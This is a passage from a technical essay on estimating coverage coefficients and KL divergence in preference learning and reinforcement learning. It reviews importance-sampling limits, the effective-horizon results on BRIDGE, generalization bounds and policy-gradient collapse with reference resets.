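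The coverage profile is easy to estimate in distillation, where the teacher's probabilities are known. It is a probability, and it can be estimated by the share of n teacher responses that the student underweights by a factor of N or more, with a standard error of at most 0.5/√n. KL divergence can be much less stable. In an example by Chen and colleagues, the target produces an outcome so rarely that it is missing from the training data. A model fitted by maximum likelihood gives that outcome zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite, although the coverage profile remains small.

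In preference learning we usually lack even samples from the comparator. A developer could estimate the comparator by putting the reward model in place of the true reward in the formula for the best KL-regularized policy, then calculate the coverage of the result. But that formula divides rewards by β, so a small β magnifies errors in the reward model. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.1 in a response's reward changes its weight by a factor of e², about 7, and an error of 0.5 changes it by a factor of about 22,000. These errors are probably largest on responses that are rare in the data, where the ratios also tend to be largest.

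Liu, Wright and White (2021), in *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty outside language modeling. People use offline reinforcement learning largely because they don't know the optimal policy, so they can't easily design data to cover it or check whether existing data covers it.

### A maximum over responses that nobody can list

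A sample gives only a lower limit on the uniform coverage coefficient, because the coefficient is a maximum. Suppose we sample a million responses from the trained policy and none has a ratio above 1,000. We can then be 95 percent confident that the total probability of responses with ratios above 1,000 is below 3 in a million, but the sample puts no upper limit on those ratios. A developer could search for text with a high ratio, such as by choosing tokens that the trained policy favors much more than the reference policy does, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such text exists.

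The limit of e^(1/β) from the previous section holds only for the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective. A trained network only approximates that solution, and even if the average error is small, the ratio can still be huge on some response.

Even when the coverage coefficient is an average of the ratios, a very rare response can make it enormous. If a response has probability 10⁻⁷ under the trained policy and 10⁻⁶⁰ under the reference policy, its ratio is 10⁵³, and it adds 10⁻⁷ × 10⁵³ = 10⁴⁶ to the coefficient.

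### How rare responses decide the average

A simple model shows how serious this is. The log ratio of a response, log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Sums of many small terms are often roughly normal, so we assume that the log ratio is normally distributed with mean m and variance s² over responses from the trained policy π.

The mean m is the KL divergence by definition. The variance is then fixed too, because the average of π₀/π over responses from π has to equal 1 (it is just the sum of the reference policy's probabilities). For a normal distribution this average is exp(−m + s²/2), so s² = 2m. The coverage coefficient is the average of π/π₀, which is

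C(π) = exp(m + s²/2) = exp(2 × KL).

An average shift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to a KL divergence of 10 over 200 tokens, which makes the coverage coefficient e²⁰, or about 4.9 × 10⁸. To see which responses contribute most to the coefficient, we weight each log ratio by the ratio itself, which moves the center of the normal curve from 10 to 30. Half of the coefficient therefore comes from responses with a log ratio above 30. That is about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean under the trained policy, which produces such a response roughly once in 260,000 draws.

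| KL divergence | Coverage coefficient | Frequency of the responses that supply half of it | Share supplied by ratios below the one-in-a-million level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 13 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 94% |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1 in 260,000 | 61% |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 8 billion | 6% |
| 50 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 1 in 10²³ | 0.00001% |

The last column shows roughly how much of the coefficient a million draws would capture. The KL divergence is much easier to estimate. When it is 10, a thousand draws give a standard error of 0.14.

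The normal model is only a convenience, and normal approximations are least reliable in the tail, which determines the answer here. Other policies with the same KL divergence can have far better coverage. Suppose a policy draws about 60,000 responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, with no ties. Its KL divergence is also 10, but no ratio can exceed 60,000, and its coverage coefficient is about 30,000. So exp(2 × KL) shouldn't be used to convert a measured KL divergence into coverage.

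### How many samples the average needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general answer. Importance sampling estimates an average over a distribution ν from draws of another distribution μ, by weighting each draw by ρ = ν/μ. Let L be the KL divergence of ν from μ, that is, the average of log ρ(Y) when Y is a draw from ν. They prove that with n = e^(L+t) draws, for any t ≥ 0, the average absolute error in estimating the mean of a function f is at most

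‖f‖ × [ e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log ρ(Y) > L + t/2) ],

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square of f under ν. In the other direction, they take f to be 1 everywhere, so that the right answer is 1. With only n = e^(L−t) draws, the chance that the estimate reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log ρ(Y) ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ).

When log ρ(Y) stays close to its mean, about e^L draws are therefore necessary and sufficient. If log ρ(Y) typically varies by an amount s, the theorem gives the required number of draws only to within a factor of e raised to a multiple of s.

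Estimating the coverage coefficient C is the case where f is 1 everywhere, μ is the trained policy π, and ν gives each response a probability of π(y|x)²/(π₀(y|x) C). The weight ρ is then π(y|x)/(π₀(y|x) C), so the importance-sampling estimate equals the estimated coefficient divided by the true one. In the normal model, L equals the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies. If that divergence is 10, the threshold is around e¹⁰, or 22,000 draws, but s is 4.5, so the threshold is uncertain by a factor of about e⁴·⁵, or 90, in each direction.

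Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, settle what happens within that range. They prove that, over a sequence of ever harder problems, the estimate divided by the true value converges to 1 exactly when ρ(Y)/n converges to zero. In the normal model, e^KL draws are then too few, because log n has to exceed the KL divergence by an amount that grows faster than the square root of the KL divergence. For example, when the KL divergence is 10, e^KL is about 22,000, and half of the coefficient comes from responses whose weight ρ exceeds that number. One such response would push the estimate above the true value, but a sample of 22,000 draws has a 92 percent chance of containing none, so most estimates are too low and a few are far too high.

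The spread within a sample does little to reveal this underestimate. With 1,000 draws at the same KL divergence, the estimate would typically be about 15 percent of the true coefficient, and its estimated standard error would be about 8 percent of the true coefficient, so the true value would lie about eleven standard errors away.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this failure. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size of at most ε⁻² × 2^(1+1/ε³) at which the estimated variance falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This holds for every μ and ν, and for every f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1, although actual convergence can take arbitrarily longer. The theorem matters in principle rather than in practice, since the bound for ε = 0.1 is about 10³⁰³. But they also show the problem at ordinary sample sizes, with an example in which each draw is 100 tosses of a fair coin, used to estimate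 an average over 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small over runs of up to a million draws and is misleading about the actual error.

As an alternative, they suggest monitoring the largest weight as a share of the total. In the example with 1,000 draws, one response would typically supply about half of the total, a clear warning. A small share is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable. In their counterexample, one outcome has half of the probability under the target distribution but appears only once in N draws, and all the weights are equal until it appears. Monitoring could likewise miss a trained policy that wrote one nearly impossible text in every billion responses.

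A developer could instead sample from a different distribution than the trained policy. Both models' next-token probabilities are available, so the developer could choose each token with probability proportional to π²/π₀ and record the sum of π²/π₀ over the vocabulary at that step. High-ratio responses would then come up often. The coverage coefficient is exactly the average product of a response's recorded sums, taken over responses drawn this way. If that product varied little between responses, a few hundred draws would be enough. How much it varies for real language models has to be measured, and the sample could still miss a rare opening that leads to an enormous sum. It may therefore be possible to estimate the trained policy's coefficient in favorable cases, but without a guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

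### What a sample can certify

To evaluate a bound, a developer needs an upper limit on coverage that is correct with high confidence. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) proves that samples alone can't provide one. Suppose a procedure takes n independent draws of a nonnegative quantity and returns a number that is at least the true mean with probability 1 − δ, for every distribution with a finite mean. Then the procedure must return infinity with probability at least 1 − δ. Any finite answer could be too low, because an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could be large enough to raise the mean above it.

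This result does not strictly apply to language models, because they give every response some positive probability, so the ratio has an upper bound. But if that bound is 10⁶⁰, a million draws without a large ratio are still consistent with an average of about 3 × 10⁵⁴. The same unseen responses could add at most 0.0004 nats to the KL divergence, because the natural logarithm of 10⁶⁰ is about 138. This is a good reason for developers to report KL divergence, even though the theorems depend on coverage.

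A finite limit becomes possible if we also assume that the standard deviation of the quantity is at most c times its mean. An inequality used in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* then gives such a limit once n exceeds (c² + 1) log(1/δ). In the normal model with a KL divergence of 10, c is about 22,000, so a developer would need 1.5 billion draws to get any finite limit at 95 percent confidence. The developer would also have to know c, which depends on even rarer responses than the coverage coefficient does.

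Even a large KL divergence is hard to certify when we have only samples from one of the distributions. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) analyzes the case where we can compute every probability under a distribution p but have only N samples from another distribution q. It proves a limit on any method that returns a lower bound on KL(p ‖ q) and is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for all p and q. For N ≥ 2 and any q, the bound such a method returns is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. With a million samples, that limit is 13.8 nats, even if the true divergence is 500.

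The proof replaces q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under p, so its KL divergence from p is at most ln N. Yet at least a quarter of the time, N draws from the mixture include none from p, and so look exactly like draws from q. In preference learning, this applies when the compared responses came from people, or from systems whose probabilities nobody recorded. A developer in that position can prove neither that coverage is good nor that it is very poor. McAllester and Stratos note that assumptions about the distributions might avoid the limit, and propose an estimator that has no guarantee but does better in their experiments.

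Suppose experts wrote ideal answers, giving us samples from the comparator, and we knew the reference policy's probabilities exactly. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) shows that even then, no finite number of samples can reliably distinguish a perfect match from a large KL or chi-squared divergence. The coverage coefficient is the chi-squared divergence up to a shift and a scale. In the paper's example, there are two outcomes, A and B. The known distribution always produces A, while the sampled one produces B either never or with a tiny probability δ. If B is possible, both divergences are infinite, but it takes about 1/δ samples to notice.

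Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, is easier to assess from samples. Testing whether two distributions are exactly equal takes on the order of √k samples, where k is the number of possible outcomes. For 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses, that is still about 10²⁵⁰ samples.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey, recommends estimating coverage from density ratios and similar proxies, and holding back a policy when coverage looks poor. Such a check can detect only poor coverage that shows up in the sample, so passing it doesn't guarantee that coverage is good.

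### Refuting and confirming realizability

Data can refute realizability. Steier describes a test for reinforcement learning that fits linear predictions of future reward and checks their errors on held-out data. If the errors grow with the number of steps in the task, the linear class is too simple. A developer can run a similar test on comparisons. If a larger class of reward models predicts fresh comparisons better than every member of a smaller class, by more than chance would explain, the smaller class does not contain the true reward.

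Passing such a test shows much less. Suppose a reward model gives one response in every pair a 70 percent chance of winning, and annotators do choose that response 70 percent of the time. The reward model may be exactly right, with annotators choosing at random with those odds, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Or all annotators may share fixed preferences that the reward model gets wrong on 30 percent of pairs, and its errors may follow no pattern that its model class can express. If annotators judge each pair once, both explanations predict the same data. Two judgments of each pair would distinguish the explanations, because the judgments would agree 58 percent of the time under the first and always under the second.

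Repeated judgments don't help with responses that are missing from the data. In the four-response problem from the previous section, both reward models fit the comparisons equally well when neither rare response had appeared. A third reward function, outside the class, could fit just as well and give both rare responses a reward of 0.3. Confirming realizability would require judgments of every response, or an assumption about how rewards on judged responses relate to rewards on the others. That assumption would need confirming too. Steier similarly calls Bellman completeness, a related but stronger condition used in reinforcement learning, "rarely checkable in practice".

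### Algorithms that may decline to answer

Testable learning, a framework introduced by Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, is a constructive response to this problem. Many efficient learning algorithms work only if their inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, and can return anything otherwise. A testable learner may instead refuse to answer. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) gives two requirements for such a learner. If it outputs a prediction rule, then with high probability the rule's error is at most opt + ε, where opt is the error of the best rule in the class. If the inputs have the assumed property, it must output a rule with high probability, which rules out a learner that always refuses.

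*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) points out that no test can establish that an arbitrary distribution is close to Gaussian in total variation distance. A learner can still guarantee its accuracy by checking only the properties its proof uses. One way is to compare averages of low powers and products of the inputs with the values a Gaussian would give. A distribution far from Gaussian may pass, but the accuracy guarantee holds for every distribution that passes.

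Testable learning has an important limitation for preference learning: it mostly checks assumptions about the inputs, and avoids realizability by comparing the learner with the best rule in its class. If that rule is poor, opt is large and a poor learner can still satisfy the guarantee. *Relatively Smart* (2026) adds that this literature is mainly about computing time, and that the realizable version of the problem is trivial when the tester can use labeled data, because the tester can measure the error directly. It names distribution shift as an exception, where the labels come from one distribution and the learner must perform well on another. Preference learning has this shift whenever people judged responses from the reference policy and the guarantee concerns the trained policy.

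The framework has spread quickly. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) sketches testable learners for data whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, a much broader condition than being Gaussian. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) lists tests for distribution shift and for assumptions about noise in the labels. With its companion paper, *Testable Testing* (2026), it extends the idea from learning a function to testing whether a function has some property, and it recommends that algorithms in general "either Tantrum or output a correct answer". Other recent work applies the framework to auctions and to counting triangles in a graph. The function classes are still far simpler than a neural network trained on comparisons. Examples are halfspaces, which classify a point by the side of a plane it falls on, and polynomial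 versions of the same rule.

In preference learning, the developer has comparisons on reference responses and can draw unlabeled responses from the trained policy. A version of the algorithm for this setting might check whether all the reward models in the class that fit the comparisons well agree about the trained policy's responses, and refuse to give a guarantee if they don't. In the four-response problem, the two reward models differ by the entire reward range on a response that DPO produces 53 percent of the time, so a few draws would be enough for a refusal.

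With neural networks, nobody can examine every reward model that fits the data. Developers could train several and check whether they agree, but others that fit might still disagree. The check also assumes realizability. In the earlier example of citations and worked examples, the linear reward models that fit the data would nearly agree about an answer with both, so the check would pass even though they all overrate it. Developers would discover the error only by having people judge answers that contain both.

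## Cases where a bound can be computed and compared with results

We can score a bound like any other prediction if we can compute its right-hand side and measure the outcome. This is rarely possible for real language models, but it is possible for small problems, where a computer can list every situation or the designers chose the true probabilities. A bound can score well on tightness and badly on ranking, or the reverse. Tightness is how close the bound comes to the measured result, and ranking is whether problems with larger bounds turn out to be harder.

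### 155 environments with every state listed

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to act by trial and error. It succeeds at some tasks and fails completely at others, and a good theory should predict which. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested several theories on BRIDGE, a dataset they built from 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video-game benchmark and 33 small grid worlds. For each environment, a program recorded every state and the result of every action. Some environments have tens of millions of states, and the researchers shortened some episodes to keep the records manageable.

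The theories bound sample complexity, here the number of steps an algorithm needs for an even chance of finding the optimal policy. Laidlaw and his coauthors compared the bounds with the results of two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, each run for five million steps. PPO, which developers also use in RLHF, found an optimal policy in 95 environments, and DQN, which estimates the value of each action, found one in 117.

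In the table below, T is the number of steps in an episode, A is the number of available actions and S is the number of states. L is the number of episodes of random play needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state. W is how many steps of future rewards one must consider to choose well, and H is the effective horizon, explained below. "Typical error" is the median factor by which the bound and PPO's measured sample complexity differ. The last column shows how often a cutoff on the bound correctly predicts whether PPO succeeds.

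| Bound | Formula | Rank correlation with PPO | Typical error | Success predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | T·Aᵀ/2 | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Covering length | T·L | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window | T²·Aᵂ | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Strategic exploration | S·A·T | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | T²·Aᴴ | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's measured result | none | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

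The earlier bounds mostly failed, but in different ways. The planning-window bound ranks environments fairly well but is off by a factor of about 100,000. The strategic-exploration bound is the tightest of the five but is a poor predictor of which environments are hard for PPO. It describes algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states, while PPO and DQN explore more or less at random, so choosing a bound by tightness alone would have meant choosing one for the wrong kind of algorithm.

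### The effective horizon

The idea of the effective horizon came from a surprising pattern. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would lead to the highest average reward if all later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of those 104 environments (77 percent) but only 15 of the other 51 (29 percent).

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the rule into an algorithm. From the current state, it tries every sequence of k actions m times, following each try with random play to the end of the episode. It then keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. This takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps, which equals T² × Aᴴ with H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the algorithm an even chance of finding the optimal policy.

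For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a smaller bound of about 184 million steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the smaller bound is still more than 100 times too large.

Delayed rewards show why the effective horizon improves on the planning window. If a game gives a point immediately for every good action, both measures are small. If it gives all the points at the end instead, the planning window grows to the full length of the episode, but the effective horizon stays the same because random play continues to the end and so includes the delayed points.

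The researchers found the regularity by exploring BRIDGE and then scored the effective horizon on BRIDGE, so its scores are probably too high. Its advantage in predicting success nearly disappears for DQN, where it is right 86 percent of the time and two of the older bounds are right 85 percent of the time. Always predicting success would be right 75 percent of the time. Computing the effective horizon normally requires the complete table of states, so nobody can calculate it for a full-length Atari game.

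*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) made the same 155 environments random by adding a 25 percent chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. In more than half of them, an agent could still come within 5 percent of the optimal return by choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. The paper also introduced SQIRL, an algorithm that explores at random and trains a neural network to predict the rewards that follow. It includes a proof that SQIRL's sample complexity is exponential only in a version of the effective horizon. SQIRL solved 69 environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN, and solved none that both PPO and DQN failed to solve. The rank correlation with PPO's sample complexity was 0.83 for SQIRL and only 0.48 for DQN.

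The correlation between SQIRL's and PPO's performance is weaker evidence for the theory than the deterministic results. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues compared PPO's performance with SQIRL's measured performance rather than with a computed bound, and they searched for SQIRL's best settings separately in each environment. The correlation suggests that the same environments are hard for both algorithms, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted this from the theorem.

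### The record in supervised learning

Supervised learning has a longer record of such comparisons because researchers can measure a model's error on both its training data and fresh data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers with different settings and computed more than 40 measures meant to predict the gap between the two errors. Measures based on the size of the network's weights often did badly, and some correlated negatively with the gap. Measures of how much perturbing the weights changes the error did best.

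Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages over thousands of networks can hide failures. They judged each measure by its worst group of experiments, for example those in which only the width of the network changed. By that standard, no measure predicted the direction of change better than a coin toss. BRIDGE's correlations are also averages over many environments, so they might hide similar failures.

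Many proofs bound the gap between training error and true error for every model in a class at once, so the bound depends on the size of the class. The obvious way to tighten a loose bound is to restrict the class to models that training could produce. In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed cases where the bound stays loose even after this restriction.

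For example, a simplified linear classifier trains on 1,000 examples. Each has one useful coordinate, equal to +0.02 or −0.02 depending on its label, and 100,000 coordinates of random noise that form a vector of length 1. One step of gradient descent from zero gives weights proportional to the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. On a new example, the useful coordinate contributes 0.4 in favor of the correct label, and the noise contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation about 0.1, so the classifier mislabels roughly 3 in 100,000 new examples.

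Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a dataset that was exactly as likely to occur as the original. But the classifier's weights contain the original noise, so on each reversed example the noise contributes about −1 and the total is −0.6. The classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong, although its true error is almost zero. Any bound that limits the gap in both directions, for all likely datasets and all classifiers that training could produce, must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1.

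This matters for preference learning because its bounds also grow with the size of a class. However, the argument applies to two-sided limits, so it might not apply to a proof that only needs to rule out models that look better than they are.

Bounds on next-token prediction have become informative for large models. The first ones, by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, guaranteed that a compressed version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has a loss of at most about 12 bits per token, compared with 15.6 bits for guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens. They also guaranteed that the model's top choice is wrong at most about 96 percent of the time, which is better than chance but useless as a description of the model. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) extended nontrivial bounds to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on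 Larger Language Models*, mainly by counting tokens instead of whole documents as data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, then derived bounds whose generalization gap shrinks as models grow, provided that data grow in proportion.

None of these bounds has to account for coverage, because the test text comes from the same distribution as the training text (C = 1).

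### The coverage profile and best-of-N

The coverage profile of Chen and colleagues is closer to the quantities in preference learning. Its formal definition, for a target distribution π and a model π̂, is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N ],

where the response y comes from the target. The KL divergence is the mean logarithm of the same ratio, so the profile describes the tail of a distribution that KL reduces to its average.

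In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and a scorer keeps the best. If the model gives good responses at least 1/N of the probability that the target gives them, then a number of samples proportional to N will usually include a good response. Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

A small KL divergence implies a small profile:

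Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e), for N > e.

Suppose the model underweights a fraction c of the target's responses by a factor of at least N. Those responses add at least c log N to the mean log ratio. The other responses can lower the mean by at most c, because probabilities sum to one. So KL is at least c(log N − 1).

The inequality is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions but gives little information about long responses. With a KL divergence of 20 nats, it allows a profile of 1, meaning complete failure, for every N below 1.3 billion. KL divergence also tends to grow with response length. Chen and colleagues show that, even in a family of models with one adjustable parameter, a model fitted to n responses of H tokens can have a KL divergence of at least H/(4n) with probability one quarter.

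The profile provably avoids most of this growth when training maximizes likelihood and the class contains the target. For models that are linear in d known features, the profile is at most about d/n, times factors that grow only logarithmically with length. If a model gives a training response N times less probability than the target does, it loses log N in log-likelihood on that response relative to the target. A model that did this often would fit the data worse than the target, so maximum likelihood would not have selected it.

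### Testing the profile on graphs

Chen and colleagues could compute the profile exactly in experiments with small transformers that find paths through graphs. Each prompt lists a graph's connections, and each response is a path from a start to a finish. The researchers wrote the rule that chose the training paths, so they knew every target probability.

One experiment varied the path length, with 8, 16 or 24 layers of nodes between start and finish. In 94 percent of prompts, only one path was valid. In 5 percent, half the layers had a fork, and the correct branch depended on a property of the whole graph that the model could not learn from the available data. In the remaining 1 percent, the target's choice among 16 paths was random. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to path length, while the profile did not depend on it.

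A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model guesses at every fork in the hard prompts and is otherwise perfect. Depending on the length, it gives the correct path a probability of 1/16, 1/256 or 1/4,096, and the KL divergence is 0.14, 0.28 or 0.42. For any N up to 16, the profile is 5 percent at all three lengths, because a response the model fails to cover counts once, no matter how little probability the model gives it.

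Another experiment compared the KL divergence and the profile as predictors of pass@N. The training data mixed two kinds of graph in a 9 to 1 ratio. The two kinds had opposite rules for choosing the correct path, and the model could not tell them apart. As training continued, the KL divergence kept falling, but the profile improved and then got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but the profile was the better predictor for large N.

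We can again reproduce the effect by hand if we assume the model divides its probability between the path the common rule would choose and the one the rare rule would choose.

| Probability of the common rule's path | KL divergence | Coverage profile at N = 4 | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 95.7% |

Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 halves the KL divergence and makes a single attempt much more reliable. It also makes the rare rule's path so unlikely that eight attempts often all miss it. A developer who plans to sample many responses is therefore better off with the model that has the higher KL divergence.

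Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to produce these effects, so the experiments show that the mechanism exists but not how often it matters in ordinary training. The finding may still be useful when the target probabilities are unknown. In the experiment with mixed rules, choosing between saved versions of the model by tournament gave a better version for large N than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence.

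### How training can lose good coverage

The theorems about preference learning so far assume that training finds the policy that maximizes its objective. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can fail to find this policy even when the reference policy covers the best response well and the reward is known exactly.

They measure response coverage, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability that a policy gives an optimal response, so smaller values are better. For a single prompt, it is the expected number of attempts needed to get an optimal response. It also equals the coverage coefficient of the policy that keeps only the optimal responses, in their original proportions.

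Their example has one prompt and a small number ε that sets the target accuracy. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6. A near-best response has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a starting probability of 1/3. About 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining half of the probability. Response coverage therefore starts at 6, and someone who drew 30 responses and kept the one with the highest reward would get the best response 99.6 percent of the time.

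Now train with plain policy gradient, also called REINFORCE, giving each response its own adjustable score. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, one step changes the score of response i by

learning rate × π(i) × ( r(i) − average reward ).

The near-best response starts with twice the probability of the best one and almost the same reward, so its score rises about twice as fast. This widens its lead, and its score rises faster still. The average reward goes up because the worthless responses are losing probability, but eventually the best response loses probability too. Once the near-best response has nearly all of the probability, the best one can barely recover, because the formula multiplies its advantage over the average, only about 3ε, by its tiny probability.

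Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that reward rises at every step of the collapse. They also prove that a policy can reach and keep a shortfall of at most ε only after response coverage has reached the order of e^(1/(4√ε)). Their explicit constants give the following figures at a learning rate of 0.2, the largest the theorem allows.

| ε | Response coverage during the collapse | Minimum number of steps |
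|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 to 37 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 390 to 8,100 | 680 |
| 0.0001 | 10 billion to 220 billion | 57 billion |

At an accuracy of 1 percent, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, and at 0.01 percent the collapse is enormous. The loss of reward is small in either case, since a policy that always gives the near-best response falls short by only 3ε. The collapse does more harm if the alternative is clearly worse than the best response, or if a developer later draws many samples and needs the best response to be among them.

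A KL penalty toward the original model doesn't prevent the collapse. To end up within ε of the best reward, the policy has to give the best response a higher probability than the near-best one, although the original model does the reverse. That requires a β of at most about 2.2ε, and a penalty this weak noticeably counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become extremely rare.

### Resetting the reference policy

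The remedy in Huang, Jiang and colleagues is to use a strong penalty and move the reference. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy becomes the new reference, and the goal is the policy proportional to

(current policy) × exp(η r),

where η = 1/β is small. If each round reaches its goal exactly, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π₀ × exp(tηr). This is the same policy that a single round with a much weaker penalty aims for, but the path to it is different. The optimal response never loses probability along the way, and after t rounds the shortfall is at most log(C₀)/(ηt), where C₀ is the original model's response coverage.

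Real training reaches each goal only approximately. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that T rounds give a shortfall of at most log(2C₀)/(ηT) if the KL divergence between each new policy and its goal stays below

1 / (64 C₀ T² log(eT)).

For most prompts, every policy along the way then gives optimal responses at least half as often as the original model did. With C₀ = 6, η = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.01, this means 249 rounds, each within about 6 billionths of a nat of its goal, and "most prompts" means at least 80 percent.

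They also prove that a version of PPO with resets can meet this requirement in a number of steps that grows only as C₀/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors and the scale of the features and rewards. This result assumes that the policy's scores and the true reward are linear in the same known features, which is another realizability assumption.

The paper's simulation shows a smaller gain than the exponential gap in the theorem. It uses a variant of the example in which the near-best response has a reward of 0.8. Plain policy gradient with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps reduced it to 520. The main paper contains no experiments on language models, though some developers already reset the reference during training.

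The constant C₀ is easier to estimate than most. If a program can check answers, a developer can sample the original model and count its successes on each prompt. But C₀ averages the inverse of the success rate, so if one prompt in a thousand has a success rate of one in a million, those prompts alone add 1,000 to C₀. With a learned reward model, the "optimal" response would be the one that the reward model scores highest. If that high score is an error, preserving coverage of the response has no benefit.

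Huang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to the same collapse because it has the same solution as the KL-regularized objective. That is plausible, but their theorem is about the steps policy gradient takes, and training can proceed very differently on two objectives with the same solution.

### Scoring a preference-learning bound

We know every constant in the four-response preference-learning problem from the section on proofs. With 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.01, the policy that χPO learns from the wrong reward model falls only 0.0012 short of always giving the safe response.

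With V = 1, R = 1, C = 2, |Π| = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula in the χPO theorem gives a bound of 0.20, about 170 times the true value, when the numerical constant from the proof is left out. Including the constant makes the bound larger than the entire reward range, and so vacuous, even though every quantity in it is known. Comparing the theories for χPO and DPO still puts the two methods in the right order, since DPO with the β discussed earlier has a shortfall of about 0.25.

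We can't judge how well a bound ranks problems in general from one problem that researchers designed to separate two methods. We would need a dataset like BRIDGE for preference learning, with many small problems taken from real use, each with a complete list of responses, known rewards and simulated annotators. It would be a fairer test than the graph tasks or the collapse example because its problems, like BRIDGE's environments, would come from sources that others had created for different purposes.

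The effective horizon might also carry over in part to language models. Laidlaw and colleagues define it for any exploration policy, and it predicted well how sample complexity changed when they started PPO from a pretrained policy. For a language model, the natural exploration policy is the reference policy. One could then test whether the best next token is usually the one that leads to the highest average reward when the reference policy finishes the response. This requires only sampled completions and a trusted reward, such as a program that checks the final answer.

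Small problems don't show how large the constants are in real systems. In the four-response problem, Huang, Zhan and colleagues chose the reference policy's probability for each response and which responses the reward model would get wrong. For a deployed language model, a developer would have to measure both.

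## Measuring coverage in real language models

A developer who can't compute a coverage coefficient can measure at least seven related quantities instead. These help answer two questions. The first is how well the compared responses cover a policy, which limits the reward model's errors on that policy's responses. The second is how well a model covers good responses, which determines whether repeated sampling or further training can find them. A policy can do well on one and badly on the other.

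### KL divergence from the reference policy

A developer can estimate KL(π ‖ π₀) by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. The only extra computation is one pass of each response through the reference model.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens, a common practice that can make a large divergence look small. The theorems depend on the total, and an average of 0.005 nats per token, which seems negligible, adds up to 40 nats over 8,000 tokens.

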